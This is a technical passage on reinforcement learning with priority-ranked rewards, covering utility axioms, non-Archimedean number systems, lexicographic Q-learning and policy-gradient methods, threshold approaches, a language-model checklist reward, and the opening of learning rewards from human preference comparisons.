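Hausner's theorem does not specify what the priorities are. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom that leaves exactly two. It singles out one infinitely bad outcome $o^\dagger$ and calls the outcomes that are not equally bad safe. The Safety First axiom requires that for any two lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^\dagger + (1 - \varepsilon)\, p \prec q$$

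In words, any chance of the disaster makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Continuity still holds among the safe lotteries, so they have an ordinary real-valued utility $u'$. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* contains a similar theorem, which assumes continuity for some of the options and an axiom of incommensurable preference for the rest.

The axiom applies only to comparisons between a risky lottery and a safe one, but independence extends it to pairs of risky lotteries. Suppose one treatment carries a 2% risk of disaster and another a 10% risk. Both contain a 2% chance of disaster, and by independence this common part can be removed. The first treatment is then safe, while the second has a risk of about 8.2%, so the first is better.

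A lottery that avoids the disaster with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise behaves like the safe lottery $p$, gets the utility

$$u = \big(\alpha - 1,\ \alpha\, u'(p)\big)$$

The first entry is minus the probability of disaster. The second is the expected utility given safety, multiplied by the probability of safety. Multiplying by this probability doesn't change the ranking, because the second entry matters only when two lotteries are equally safe.

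For example, an agent can take a safe route that scores 1, or a fast route on which it crashes with probability $p$. The fast route scores 10 if the agent doesn't crash and 0 if it does. With $p = 0.1$, the safe route has utility $(0, 1)$ and the fast route has $(-0.1, 9)$. The agent takes the safe route, as it would for any other positive $p$.

For sequences, the paper derives a recursive equation like Bellman's. Let $e$ be an event that does not end the sequence, and $\tau$ what follows it. Then

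$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\ (1 + u_1(\tau))\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau)\big)$$

The first entry passes back unchanged, without discounting. The factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the future is safe, so a reward counts only if no disaster follows. Suppose the agent earns 5 now and then takes the fast route with $p = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. The second entry is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.9 \times 9 = 12.6$. Direct calculation gives the same value, since the agent gets $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$ with probability 0.9, and otherwise the crash cancels both rewards.

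### Which policies remain optimal

Every ordinary discounted decision process with finitely many states and actions has a policy that is best from every starting state, uses the same rule at every step and never randomises. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves the same for lexicographic rewards. The proof handles one priority at a time. It removes every action that is not optimal for the first priority, then solves what is left as an ordinary problem for the second.

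However, the theorem does not cover the paper's own safety construction. In vector form, the construction multiplies the utility of the future by the matrix

$$\Gamma(e) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ r(e) & \gamma(e) \end{pmatrix}$$

while the theorem assumes that every diagonal entry is below 1. The first entry has to be exactly 1, since a later disaster is as bad as an early one.

The gap is easy to close for disasters if $\gamma(e)$ stays below 1 and an endless run without a disaster counts as safe. Let $V$ be the highest probability of safety that the agent can still achieve. If the agent takes only actions that keep the expected value of $V$ unchanged, then the expected $V$ at every later time equals the starting $V$. Since $V$ is 0 after a disaster and at most 1 otherwise, the probability that the agent has avoided disaster so far is at least the starting $V$. Every such policy is therefore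 as safe as possible, and the agent can use the second priority to choose among them.

A diagonal entry of 1 can leave the agent with no optimal policy when the first priority is to reach a goal. Suppose the agent stands next to the goal and earns 1 in second-priority reward for each step it waits. However many steps it waits before moving, it still reaches the goal with certainty, and waiting one more step would earn it more. But if it waits forever, it never reaches the goal. So no policy is optimal, with or without randomising. In this example, an optimal policy does exist if the second priority is instead to save time.

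Constrained decision processes are a common alternative. The agent maximises one expected reward while keeping the expected total of another quantity, such as crashes, within a limit. Suppose the limit on crashes is 5%. The safe route earns 1 and never leads to a crash, while the fast route earns 9 and leads to a crash 10% of the time. An agent that never randomises has to take the safe route and earns 1. If it tosses a fair coin to choose a route, it crashes 5% of the time and earns $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 9 = 5$ on average.

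The best rule can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. If half of all trips start somewhere with no crash risk, the agent can take the fast route on the other half and still crash only 5% of the time overall. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* traces these differences to the axioms: constrained processes violate both independence and continuity, while lexicographic ones violate only continuity.

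With a limit of zero, the constraint matches strict priority as long as some policy has no risk. In Zhao and colleagues' cancer simulation, every month carries some risk of death, so no policy meets a limit of zero, but strict priority still selects the policy with the lowest risk.

### Laurent series, hyperreals and surreals

A formal Laurent series is a sum of powers of a symbol $\epsilon$, with real coefficients and only finitely many negative powers. One can think of $\epsilon$ as a positive number smaller than every positive real number, which makes $\epsilon^{-1}$ larger than every real number. The larger of two series is the one with the larger coefficient at the lowest power where their coefficients differ. For example, $999{,}999\,\epsilon^5$ is smaller than $0.00001\,\epsilon^4$, because the first has a coefficient of 0 at $\epsilon^4$.

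This is lexicographic comparison in another notation. The priority vector $(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_d)$ corresponds to

$$x_1 + x_2\,\epsilon + \dots + x_d\,\epsilon^{d-1}$$

Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, define truncation as deleting all terms from a chosen power onwards. Truncating $1 + \epsilon + 2\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^3 + \dots$ at the third power leaves $1 + \epsilon + 2\epsilon^2$, which is the vector $(1, 1, 2)$. A finite priority vector is therefore a truncated Laurent series. Adding rewards and multiplying them by real numbers work the same way in both notations, and an expected return with a real discount factor requires only these operations. The notations differ only when two rewards are multiplied together, because a product such as $\epsilon \times \epsilon = \epsilon^2$ may have too high a power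 to fit in the vector.

A penalty of $\epsilon^{-1}$ also avoids the problem with a reward of minus infinity, which makes all risky routes equally bad. The fast route is then worth $10(1 - p) - p\,\epsilon^{-1}$, which is below 1 for every positive $p$. A route with a 1% risk is still better than one with a 50% risk, because the coefficient of $\epsilon^{-1}$ is $-0.01$ for the first and $-0.5$ for the second.

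A computer can store Laurent series with finitely many terms and compare them exactly if the coefficients are, for example, fractions. If the series have infinitely many terms and two programs generate the same coefficients, the comparison never finishes. *On a New Measure on the Levi-Civita Field R* (Restrepo Borrero, Srivastava and Shamseddine, 2022) discusses a related system that also allows fractional powers, with only finitely many below any given bound. It reports that computers can work with these numbers, for example to calculate derivatives quickly and accurately.

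Restrepo Borrero and colleagues explain that an infinite series in this system converges exactly when its terms shrink to zero, meaning that they eventually fall below every positive number, including $\epsilon$. The powers of 0.9 never fall below $\epsilon$, so the sum $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ has no limit in this sense, although its ordinary value is 10. Calculating an endless discounted return therefore requires taking the limit of each coefficient separately, which again means treating the reward as a vector.

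Alexander thinks Laurent series could be fairly practical for simple environments but are too small for general intelligence. Each power in the sequence $\epsilon^{-1}, \epsilon^{-2}, \epsilon^{-3}, \ldots$ is infinitely larger than the one before, and no Laurent series is larger than all of them, since it has only finitely many negative powers. Laurent series therefore couldn't represent the rewards of a task with infinitely many such levels and one outcome above them all.

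His formal argument replaces significant steps with jumps past a whole infinite chain. A collection is semi-Archimedean if an infinite series of such jumps always rises significantly above every member of the collection. He proves that Laurent series are semi-Archimedean and states that the strength of mathematical theories is not.

The proof depends on how he measures a significant difference between two series. He compares only their leading terms, so $5\epsilon^{-1} + 3$ and $5\epsilon^{-1} + 100$ do not differ significantly. Suppose we instead subtract one series from the other and count the difference as significant if its leading coefficient is at least 1. Then $\epsilon, \epsilon + \epsilon^2, \epsilon + 2\epsilon^2, \dots$ is a rising chain significantly below $2\epsilon$, so going from $\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$ is a jump. Each step to the next multiple of $\epsilon$ is also a jump,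 but all these multiples stay below 1. On this measure, Laurent series are not semi-Archimedean, and the formal argument against them fails. However, there is still no Laurent series above all the powers of $\epsilon^{-1}$.

More general exponents remove that limit too. For example, if exponents are pairs of whole numbers in lexicographic order, $(-1, 0)$ is below $(0, -n)$ for every positive $n$, so $\epsilon^{(-1, 0)}$ is larger than all the infinite quantities $\epsilon^{(0, -n)}$. Pedersen and Alexander prove that with suitable exponents, power series can represent any totally ordered linear space, meaning any collection in which one can add and rescale without disturbing the order. They conclude that every complete and coherent system of preferences over gambles has a utility function of this kind. Coherence roughly means that no finite set of exchanges a person would accept adds up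 to a loss.

The other two systems Alexander considers are larger but harder to use. A hyperreal number is, in the usual construction, an infinite sequence of real numbers, and one sequence is larger than another if it is larger at "most" positions. Thus $1, 2, 3, \dots$ is larger than every constant sequence. A free ultrafilter determines which sets of positions count as most, which is needed to compare, for instance, $0, 1, 0, 1, \dots$ with the constant ½. Free ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down, so a computer cannot make these comparisons in general.

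John Conway's surreal numbers can be constructed without an ultrafilter. Each number has a left set and a right set of numbers from earlier stages, and it is greater than everything in the left set and less than everything in the right set. For example, ½ has 0 on its left and 1 on its right, while the infinite number $\omega$ has all the whole numbers on its left and nothing on its right. To check that $x \le y$, we check that nothing in the left set of $x$ is at least $y$ and nothing in the right set of $y$ is at most $x$. Each of these comparisons replaces $x$ or $y$ with an earlier number.

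| System | How to compare two numbers | What a computer can do | Alexander's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laurent series | First differing coefficient | Exact work with finitely many terms | Fairly practical, but too small for general intelligence |
| Hyperreals | Larger at "most" positions | No general method of comparison | Useful for proving theorems, probably not as rewards |
| Surreals | Recursion through left and right sets | Only a computable part | Most promising, but hardly practical |

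Even the computable surreals form an endless hierarchy of stages, and Alexander argues that any one agent can understand only some of them. A designer with a short list of priorities doesn't need a number system this large.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A designer could also keep real numbers and make the penalty for a crash very large. With a penalty of $M$, the fast route is worth $10(1 - p) - pM$, so the agent prefers the safe route only if

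$$M > \frac{9 - 10p}{p}$$

The table compares a fixed penalty of 1,000 with a 5% limit on crashes and with strict priority.

| Crash probability | Penalty needed for the safe route | Choice with $M = 1{,}000$ | Choice with a 5% limit | Choice with strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 80 | Safe | Each route half the time | Safe |
| 0.001 | More than 8,990 | Fast | Fast | Safe |
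| 0.000001 | More than 8,999,990 | Fast | Fast | Safe |

As $p$ approaches zero, the necessary penalty grows without limit, so no fixed penalty makes the safe route optimal in every environment. In a known environment with finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty always exists, because only finitely many deterministic policies need to be compared. If $\delta$ is the smallest nonzero difference between their crash probabilities and $R$ is the largest difference between their other expected rewards, any penalty above $R/\delta$ gives the same choice as strict priority. In the dosing example, a penalty above about 228 was enough.

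*Beyond Scalar Rewards* concedes that a simpler, single reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed. But $\delta$ can be tiny even in a small environment. If a crash requires ten independent failures that each have a 10% chance, its probability is one in ten billion, and the penalty has to be about 90 billion. Ranked rewards have an advantage when the designer does not know the environment in advance and so cannot calculate $\delta$.

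### The objection from tiny risks

The last row of the table can also count against strict priority, as can the case where it rejects a near-certain cure because of one extra death in a billion. The agent gives up 9 units of reward on every trip to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. If every route has some risk, it takes the safest one, however slow. If a hospital ranked preventing deaths above everything else, the same rule would have it spend its entire budget on a tiny reduction in deaths. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts that strict priority suits only objectives that one cannot trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

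Estimating the risks makes this worse, because the second priority matters only in a tie. Suppose two routes both have a true crash risk of 1%, and an agent simulates each of them 10,000 times. The two crash counts will be equal only about 3% of the time. Otherwise, random noise determines which route looks safer, and the agent ignores the reward even if one route's reward is a thousand times larger.

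Ignoring differences in risk below some threshold, such as one percentage point, is an obvious remedy, but it can produce a cycle when applied to pairs of options. Suppose routes A, B and C have risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2% and rewards of 1, 2 and 3. B beats A because their risks differ by less than one point and B has the higher reward, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's risk is lower by more than one point. These preferences violate transitivity, which Hausner's theorem requires.

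Strict priority is easier to defend when many policies tie on the first priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* suggests keeping an AI system inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent it from acting on the outside world. If many of its policies carry exactly zero risk of leaving the sandbox, the second priority can still determine which of them is best. But if every policy carries a slightly different risk, a large finite penalty is probably closer to what the designer wants.

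## Learning algorithms for rewards ranked by priority

An agent that knows the exact value of every action can use the second priority to choose among actions that tie on the first. A learning agent has only noisy estimates, which rarely tie even when the true values are equal, as with the two simulated routes that had the same crash risk.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of such estimates. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, the agent moves the entry a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, towards what it has just observed:

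$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. If an agent kept one such table for each priority and compared its estimates strictly, it would almost always find a single best action in the first table, so the other tables would almost never affect its choice.

### Lexicographic Q-learning

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) lets the second priority count by treating values as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance $\tau$. The agent keeps one table of values for each priority. In each state, it keeps the actions whose first-priority value is within $\tau$ of the best. Among these, it keeps the ones whose second-priority value is within $\tau$ of the best remaining value, and so on down the list. It then picks at random from the remaining actions. To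 keep exploring, it ignores the tables and tries any action with a small probability that shrinks over time.

The update also changes. For priority $i$, the maximum covers only $\Delta_i(s')$, the actions in the next state that have passed the filters of all higher priorities:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a')\Big]$$

For example, suppose the next state offers a safe action with a comfort value of 1 and a dangerous action with a comfort value of 10. Taking the maximum over both actions would give that state a comfort value of 10, but the agent will always choose the safe action and get 1.

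Skalse and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under the following conditions. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. Either all discount factors must be below 1 or every policy must eventually reach an end state. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. The tolerance must be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions in a state.

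As printed, the last condition cannot hold if any two actions tie, because the smallest gap is then zero. But without ties, only the first priority would ever matter. The condition must therefore mean the smallest nonzero gap. But to calculate this gap, the designer would need to know the true action values, which the agent is supposed to learn.

### Choosing the tolerance

Suppose a state has two actions, and we read the first-priority value as the probability of survival and the second as comfort. Action A has values of 0.900 and 1, and action B has values of 0.895 and 10. With a tolerance of 0.01, both actions pass the first filter, so the agent chooses B for its higher comfort. Under strict priority, the agent would choose A, because its probability of survival is half a percentage point higher.

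With a tolerance of 0.001 and exact estimates, only A passes. But if each first-priority estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, A alone passes about 61% of the time, B alone about 34%, and both about 5%. The agent still chooses B in about 39% of cases, mostly because of noise.

The tolerance must therefore be larger than the estimation errors but smaller than the smallest gap that matters. In this example, the errors would have to be well below 0.005. If the errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, as the errors of averages do, reducing them from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 100 times as much data.

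The tolerance could also start large and shrink. Skalse and colleagues expect this to work if it shrinks slowly enough, but do not prove it. If the tolerance shrinks faster than the errors, the agent may keep rejecting an action that is tied for best.

They do prove a limit on the damage from a tolerance that is too large. In the long run, the expected first-priority return is at most

$$\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

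below the optimum. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this is 1.0, which is more than the entire first-priority value of 0.900 in the example. The bound cannot be improved in general. In an environment with a single state, where one action earns 0.01 at every step and another earns nothing, the tolerance allows the agent to choose the second action forever and lose the full 1.0. To keep the loss below 0.01, the tolerance would have to be 0.0001, and the estimates would have to be more accurate still.

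The loss builds up because the first table estimates what happens if the agent acts perfectly from the next step on. Suppose a fast action carries a 1% risk of death at every step and a careful one carries none. Without discounting, the survival value is 1 for the careful action and 0.99 for the fast one, since its estimate includes only one risky step. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows the fast action at every step. After 100 fast steps, the probability of survival is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

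The same bound holds for the second priority, compared with a lexicographically optimal policy. There is no such bound for lower priorities, because the tolerance can allow an action that strict comparison would have excluded, and this action may be arbitrarily bad on the third priority.

### Policy gradients and a penalty that adjusts itself

Tables are impractical when there are very many states. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, in the direction that increases the expected return. Skalse and colleagues adapt them to ranked rewards with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for maximising one quantity under limits on others. Let $K_1(\theta)$ and $K_2(\theta)$ be the objectives for the first two priorities, and $k_1$ the level that the policy has already reached on the first. The agent should increase $K_2$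 while keeping $K_1$ at $k_1 - \tau$ or above, so it works with

$$L(\theta, \lambda) = K_2(\theta) + \lambda\,\big(K_1(\theta) - k_1 + \tau\big)$$

The algorithm updates the policy to increase $L$. It raises the multiplier $\lambda$ while $K_1$ is below the required level and lowers it, but never below zero, while $K_1$ is above that level.

Skalse and colleagues train on all priorities at once, because finishing each one before starting the next may be slow. Their learning rates shrink at different speeds. Policy updates for the second priority shrink relative to those for the first, and changes to each multiplier shrink relative to the policy updates it regulates. In the limit, the faster quantities settle before the slower ones move appreciably, so the result is the same as training on one priority after another.

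The earlier choice of routes shows what the multiplier does. The safe route is worth 1, while the fast route is worth 9 on average but leads to a crash 10% of the time. If the agent takes the fast route with probability $x$, the first objective is $-0.1x$ and the second is $1 + 8x$. With $k_1 = 0$ and a tolerance of 0.001,

$$L = 1 + 8x + \lambda\,(0.001 - 0.1x)$$

While $\lambda$ is below 80, a higher $x$ increases $L$, so the agent takes the fast route more often. Once the crash probability exceeds 0.001, $\lambda$ rises. These two effects balance at $\lambda = 80$ and $x = 0.01$. A penalty of 80 per crash makes the two routes equally good, so the algorithm in effect searches for the finite penalty that the designer could not calculate.

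This search can be extremely slow when the risk is tiny. If the fast route leads to a crash once in a million trips, the penalty $\lambda$ has to reach about 9 million. Each update raises $\lambda$ by at most one millionth, because the crash probability can exceed its limit by at most one in a million and the convergence conditions keep the learning rate at or below 1. Starting from zero, $\lambda$ would need at least 9 trillion updates. The designer could speed this up by multiplying the first reward by a million, but would have to know roughly how small the risk was.

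Under the convergence theorem, the method inherits the guarantees of the algorithm it is built on. Skalse and colleagues use two well-known policy-gradient algorithms, A2C and PPO. The lexicographic version of A2C converges to a local optimum, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement. The lexicographic version of PPO comes close to a global optimum under stronger assumptions, including two-layer neural networks, and the remaining error approaches zero as the width of the networks grows without bound.

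### Tests on safety tasks

In a first experiment, Skalse and colleagues generated 30 random environments for each trial, with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and varied the number of rewards. The number of episodes needed for training grew less than proportionally with the number of rewards.

They then compared three lexicographic algorithms with three algorithms for constrained problems, running each ten times in each of three environments. The lexicographic algorithms were the versions of A2C and PPO and a version of lexicographic Q-learning that used a neural network instead of tables. All three minimised a safety cost first and maximised reward second. Among the constrained algorithms, RCPO limits the expected cost, VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost to 5%, and AproPO takes a target range for both reward and cost.

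| Environment | Safety cost | Cost limit for RCPO | Result for the lexicographic algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartSafe: balance a pole on a cart | Cart leaves a safe region | 10 | All quite safe; the Q-learning version earns the most reward of the safer algorithms |
| GridNav: cross a grid to a goal, with random moves 10% of the time | Entering unsafe squares | 5 | The Q-learning version is safest but earns no reward; the other two earn the most |
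| Intersection: drive through dense traffic | 1 per collision | 1 | About as many collisions as a random agent, but more reward |

These results are encouraging for the first two environments, where at least one lexicographic algorithm matched or beat the constrained ones without needing a cost limit. GridNav also illustrates the objection from tiny risks. Random moves may put an agent on an unsafe square on its way to the goal, so when safety comes first, the best policy may be to stay away from the goal.

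In the traffic environment, none of the algorithms learned to avoid collisions. Skalse and colleagues describe the lexicographic ones as failing gracefully, because they still improved on the second priority. This is good behaviour if the first priority cannot be achieved, but the algorithm cannot distinguish that case from one where the agent has not learned how to avoid collisions. In the second case, the agent will cross the intersection for the reward while crashing about as often as a random driver.

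A separate test varied the tolerance of the Q-learning version in CartSafe from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Performance changed only gradually, so the exact tolerance may matter less in some environments than the worst-case bound suggests.

### Thresholds and the Bellman equation

Sometimes a designer doesn't want strict priority, because improvement beyond some level no longer matters. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, study rankings that give every priority except the last a threshold and treat all values above it as equal. Their example of a threshold is having to arrive within 30 minutes. A slack instead allows some loss relative to the best achievable value, such as arriving at most 20% later than the fastest route would allow. Thresholds produce many exact ties, so the second priority can affect the choice. Zoltán Gábor,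 Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári had already proposed a version of Q-learning with thresholds in 1998.

However, the Bellman optimality equation does not hold for thresholds. It requires that the best way to continue from a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Suppose an agent needs at least 10 first-priority points over a whole trajectory and comes to a junction. One road gives 2 more first-priority points and 9 second-priority points, and the other gives 7 and 1. An agent that already has 8 first-priority points should take the first road, because it will reach 10 and collect more second-priority points. An agent with 3 must take the second road to reach 10. A table with one entry for each state and action cannot represent both choices, because its entries do not depend on the points already collected.

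Adding the points collected so far to the state solves this example but requires a larger table. The expanded state is not enough if the threshold applies to the average over many trajectories, because one trajectory can then make up for a shortfall in another. The constrained agent in the earlier example could take the fast route on half of its trips for the same reason.

Tercan and Prabhu show that thresholds and slacks also fail in a simple maze. The direct route to the goal takes two steps but crosses a bad square, while a detour around the square takes four. The first priority is to reach the goal, which earns a reward of 1, and the second is to avoid bad squares. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step has a value of 0.99 on the direct route and $0.99^3$, or about 0.970, on the detour. The slack must therefore be at least 0.0197 to allow the detour.

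Next to the goal, entering it is worth 1 and waiting for one step is worth 0.99. Waiting incurs no penalty on the second priority, so only a slack below 0.01 rules out waiting. Any slack that allows the detour therefore also lets the agent wait next to the goal forever, for the same reason that a tolerance allowed one risky step after another. In this maze, a single slack works only if the discount factor is below about 0.62. A fixed threshold has the same problem, because one low enough to allow the detour at the start also allows waiting next to the goal.

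Longer mazes are a problem even if something else makes the agent finish. With discounting, a two-step detour reduces first-priority value more near the goal than far from it. A slack large enough to allow a late detour therefore also allows every earlier two-step detour, including those around squares barely worth avoiding.

Tercan and Prabhu first tried to repair the method by estimating values from the agent's actual behaviour instead of assuming it would act optimally later, but the policy kept oscillating. Their main proposal is a policy-gradient method that needs no table of optimal values. The method improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If the best direction for this objective would harm one that has already met its threshold, the method tilts the direction until it clearly favours both. The designer chooses a setting that controls how far it tilts.

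The evidence for this method is modest. In a maze where the first priority was to avoid penalties along the way, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in at least 90% of 100 episodes. When the first priority was to reach the goal, only 4 of 10 did, after 4,000 training episodes. The third task was to find a particular fruit in a tree with five levels of branches and six kinds of nutrient. The method succeeded with the right tilt setting, while Q-learning with thresholds failed.

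The designer can also solve a thresholded problem as a series of constrained ones. The designer first checks whether any policy meets the first threshold, then whether any policy meets the first two, and so on until the thresholds become incompatible. This requires solving at most one constrained problem per objective.

### Prioritised soft Q-decomposition

A robot arm has a continuous range of movements, so an algorithm can't filter them one by one as it can the four directions in a maze. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) handles such actions with soft Q-learning, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The agent favors better actions but keeps many good alternatives open, so it has more options for satisfying lower priorities.

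For two priorities, let $c_1(s,a)$ be 1 if the action is within the tolerance of the best first-priority value, and 0 otherwise. The combined value is

$$Q(s,a) = \ln c_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a)$$

Since $\ln 1 = 0$ and $\ln 0$ counts as minus infinity, allowed actions keep their second-priority value and forbidden actions have probability zero. In the earlier example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows both actions, and the agent chooses B about 99.99% of the time, because $e^{10}$ is about 8,100 times $e^1$. With a tolerance of 0.001 and exact values, it always chooses A.

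This use of minus infinity avoids the problem with an infinite penalty for death, which made every treatment equally bad. The agent compares each action with the best one available, so the best action is always allowed, even if it carries some risk.

The method also lets a designer train each task separately and combine the results later. Rietz and colleagues tested this with an agent that had to reach the top of a two-dimensional plane while avoiding an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. Without further training, the combined agent never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes got stuck inside the U. The second-priority values came from an agent that could drive straight through the obstacle, so they were too high for positions inside the U. Relearning these values from the old data, with forbidden actions excluded, taught the agent to drive out and around.

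The comparison with five other methods tested whether an agent that had learned to avoid the obstacle would keep avoiding it while learning to reach the goal. The other methods included versions of PPO and another common algorithm with an added penalty for departing from the safe policy. Only prioritised soft Q-decomposition had no collisions throughout. It earned less second-priority reward than some of the others, whose agents took a shortcut through the obstacle. The method also worked on a simulated robot arm with nine action dimensions, which had to reach a target without entering a forbidden block.

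Rietz and colleagues prove convergence for a finite set of actions, but their practical version uses neural networks and random samples. The designer still has to set the tolerances by hand, on the same scale as the learned values, which may be hard to interpret. Rietz and colleagues suggest checking the values in a few important states and choosing a tolerance that excludes the clearly undesirable actions. This works for avoiding an obstacle, where a collision is much worse than any safe movement, but is harder when risks differ only slightly.

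### A checklist reward for a language model

*EvoIdeator* (2026), from Huawei and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, applies the idea of ranked rewards to a language model that writes research proposals. A second language model judges each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks, and method. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length. The paper describes its reward as lexicographic, but combines the judgements into a single number. If a proposal meets $P$ primary and $S$ secondary criteria, the printed formula gives

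$$r = \begin{cases} P & \text{if } P \ge 4 \\ P + S & \text{if } P \le 3 \end{cases}$$

The purpose is to reward any progress early in training, then stop secondary criteria from diluting the signal once nearly all primary ones are met. But the formula does not rank proposals by priority:

| Primary criteria met | Reward with no secondary criteria met | Reward with all four met |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
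| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A proposal that meets three primary criteria and all the secondary ones scores 7, while one that meets all five primary criteria scores 5. If the first proposal meets a fourth primary criterion, its reward drops from 7 to 4. Secondary criteria do not break ties among proposals that meet four primary criteria or among those that meet all five, although breaking ties is the only role a lexicographic order would give them.

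A reward of $5P + S$ would rank finished proposals correctly, because $S$ is never more than 4. The three proposals would score 19, 25 and 24. But when outcomes are uncertain, a model trained to maximise the average reward would still trade a 10% chance of losing a primary criterion for the certain gain of a secondary one, because the risk lowers the expected reward by only 0.5 and the gain raises it by 1.

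The drop in the printed formula probably affected training. On 96 test questions, the trained model's revised proposals met an average of about 3.2 primary and 2.6 secondary criteria. With 2.6 secondary criteria, a proposal scores about 5.6 if it meets three primary criteria but only 4 if it meets four. Most first drafts met far fewer primary criteria, about 1.5 on average, so their reward mostly counted every criterion equally. A different model judged the proposals during training, so the averages there may have been somewhat different.

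The trained model improved on Qwen3-4B, the small open model it started from. After revision, it outscored the much larger Gemini 3 Flash on four of the five primary criteria, although some differences were within the margin of error. It scored only 0.18 for length, against 0.33 for the untrained model, and *EvoIdeator* attributes this low score to the priority given to scientific rigour. But length scores also fell after revision for every other model compared, none of which had trained on this reward, so revision seems to make proposals too long regardless. The experiments do not compare the reward with a plain count of the nine criteria, so they do not show that ranking the criteria contributed to the improvement.

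## Fitting a numerical reward to comparisons

With ranked rewards, a designer doesn't have to decide how much of one priority is worth a given amount of another, but still has to write down a number for each. With comparisons, a judge only has to say which of two behaviours is better. Most methods then fit a real-valued reward to the judge's answers and train the agent on it. The reward is therefore still numerical, but its values come from a statistical model instead of a designer.

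### Policies, preference models and utilities

Wirth and colleagues divide preference-based methods by what the algorithm learns.

| What the algorithm learns | How it uses comparisons | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | Lets candidate policies compete and keeps the winners | Each new pair of policies needs fresh comparisons |
| A preference model | Predicts which of two actions is better in a given state | Needs a prediction for every pair of actions |
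| A utility function | Gives each trajectory a real-valued score, which the agent maximises | Errors in the score mislead the agent |

An algorithm can also learn a policy without a competition, by favouring policies whose trajectories resemble the ones the judge preferred. This requires a measure of distance between trajectories, which is hard to define when states have many dimensions.

Fürnkranz and colleagues learn a preference model by training a separate classifier for each pair of actions. The agent takes the action that wins the most predicted comparisons. This requires six classifiers for four actions and 190 for twenty. A robot arm with a continuous range of movements has infinitely many pairs of actions, so it is impossible to train a classifier for each one.

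This approach probably came to dominate mainly because a utility function can score new trajectories without asking the judge again. Deep reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could watch. If the utility is the sum of the rewards for each step, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can also learn to maximize it.

A scalar utility may not exist even when every pair of trajectories is comparable, so Wirth and colleagues' claim that one always does is too strong. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every pair is comparable, but no utility function fits. Debreu's lexicographic order is complete and transitive, and has no real-valued utility either. A utility does exist for finitely many trajectories in a consistent order. However, the agent then maximises expected utility, which is right only if the judge's preferences over lotteries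 also satisfy independence and continuity.

### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the utility route to deep neural networks. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The program selects pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour. A judge picks the better clip, calls them equally good, or says that they cannot be compared.
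3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

The reward model gives each step a number $\hat r(s,a)$. Let $\hat R(c)$ be the sum of these numbers along clip $c$. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts the judge's choice:

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(c_1)}}{e^{\hat R(c_1)} + e^{\hat R(c_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat R(c_1) - \hat R(c_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

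If the two clips' rewards have equal sums, each clip has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the clip with the higher sum a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over all recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \ln P(c_1 \succ c_2) + \mu_2 \ln P(c_2 \succ c_1)\Big]$$

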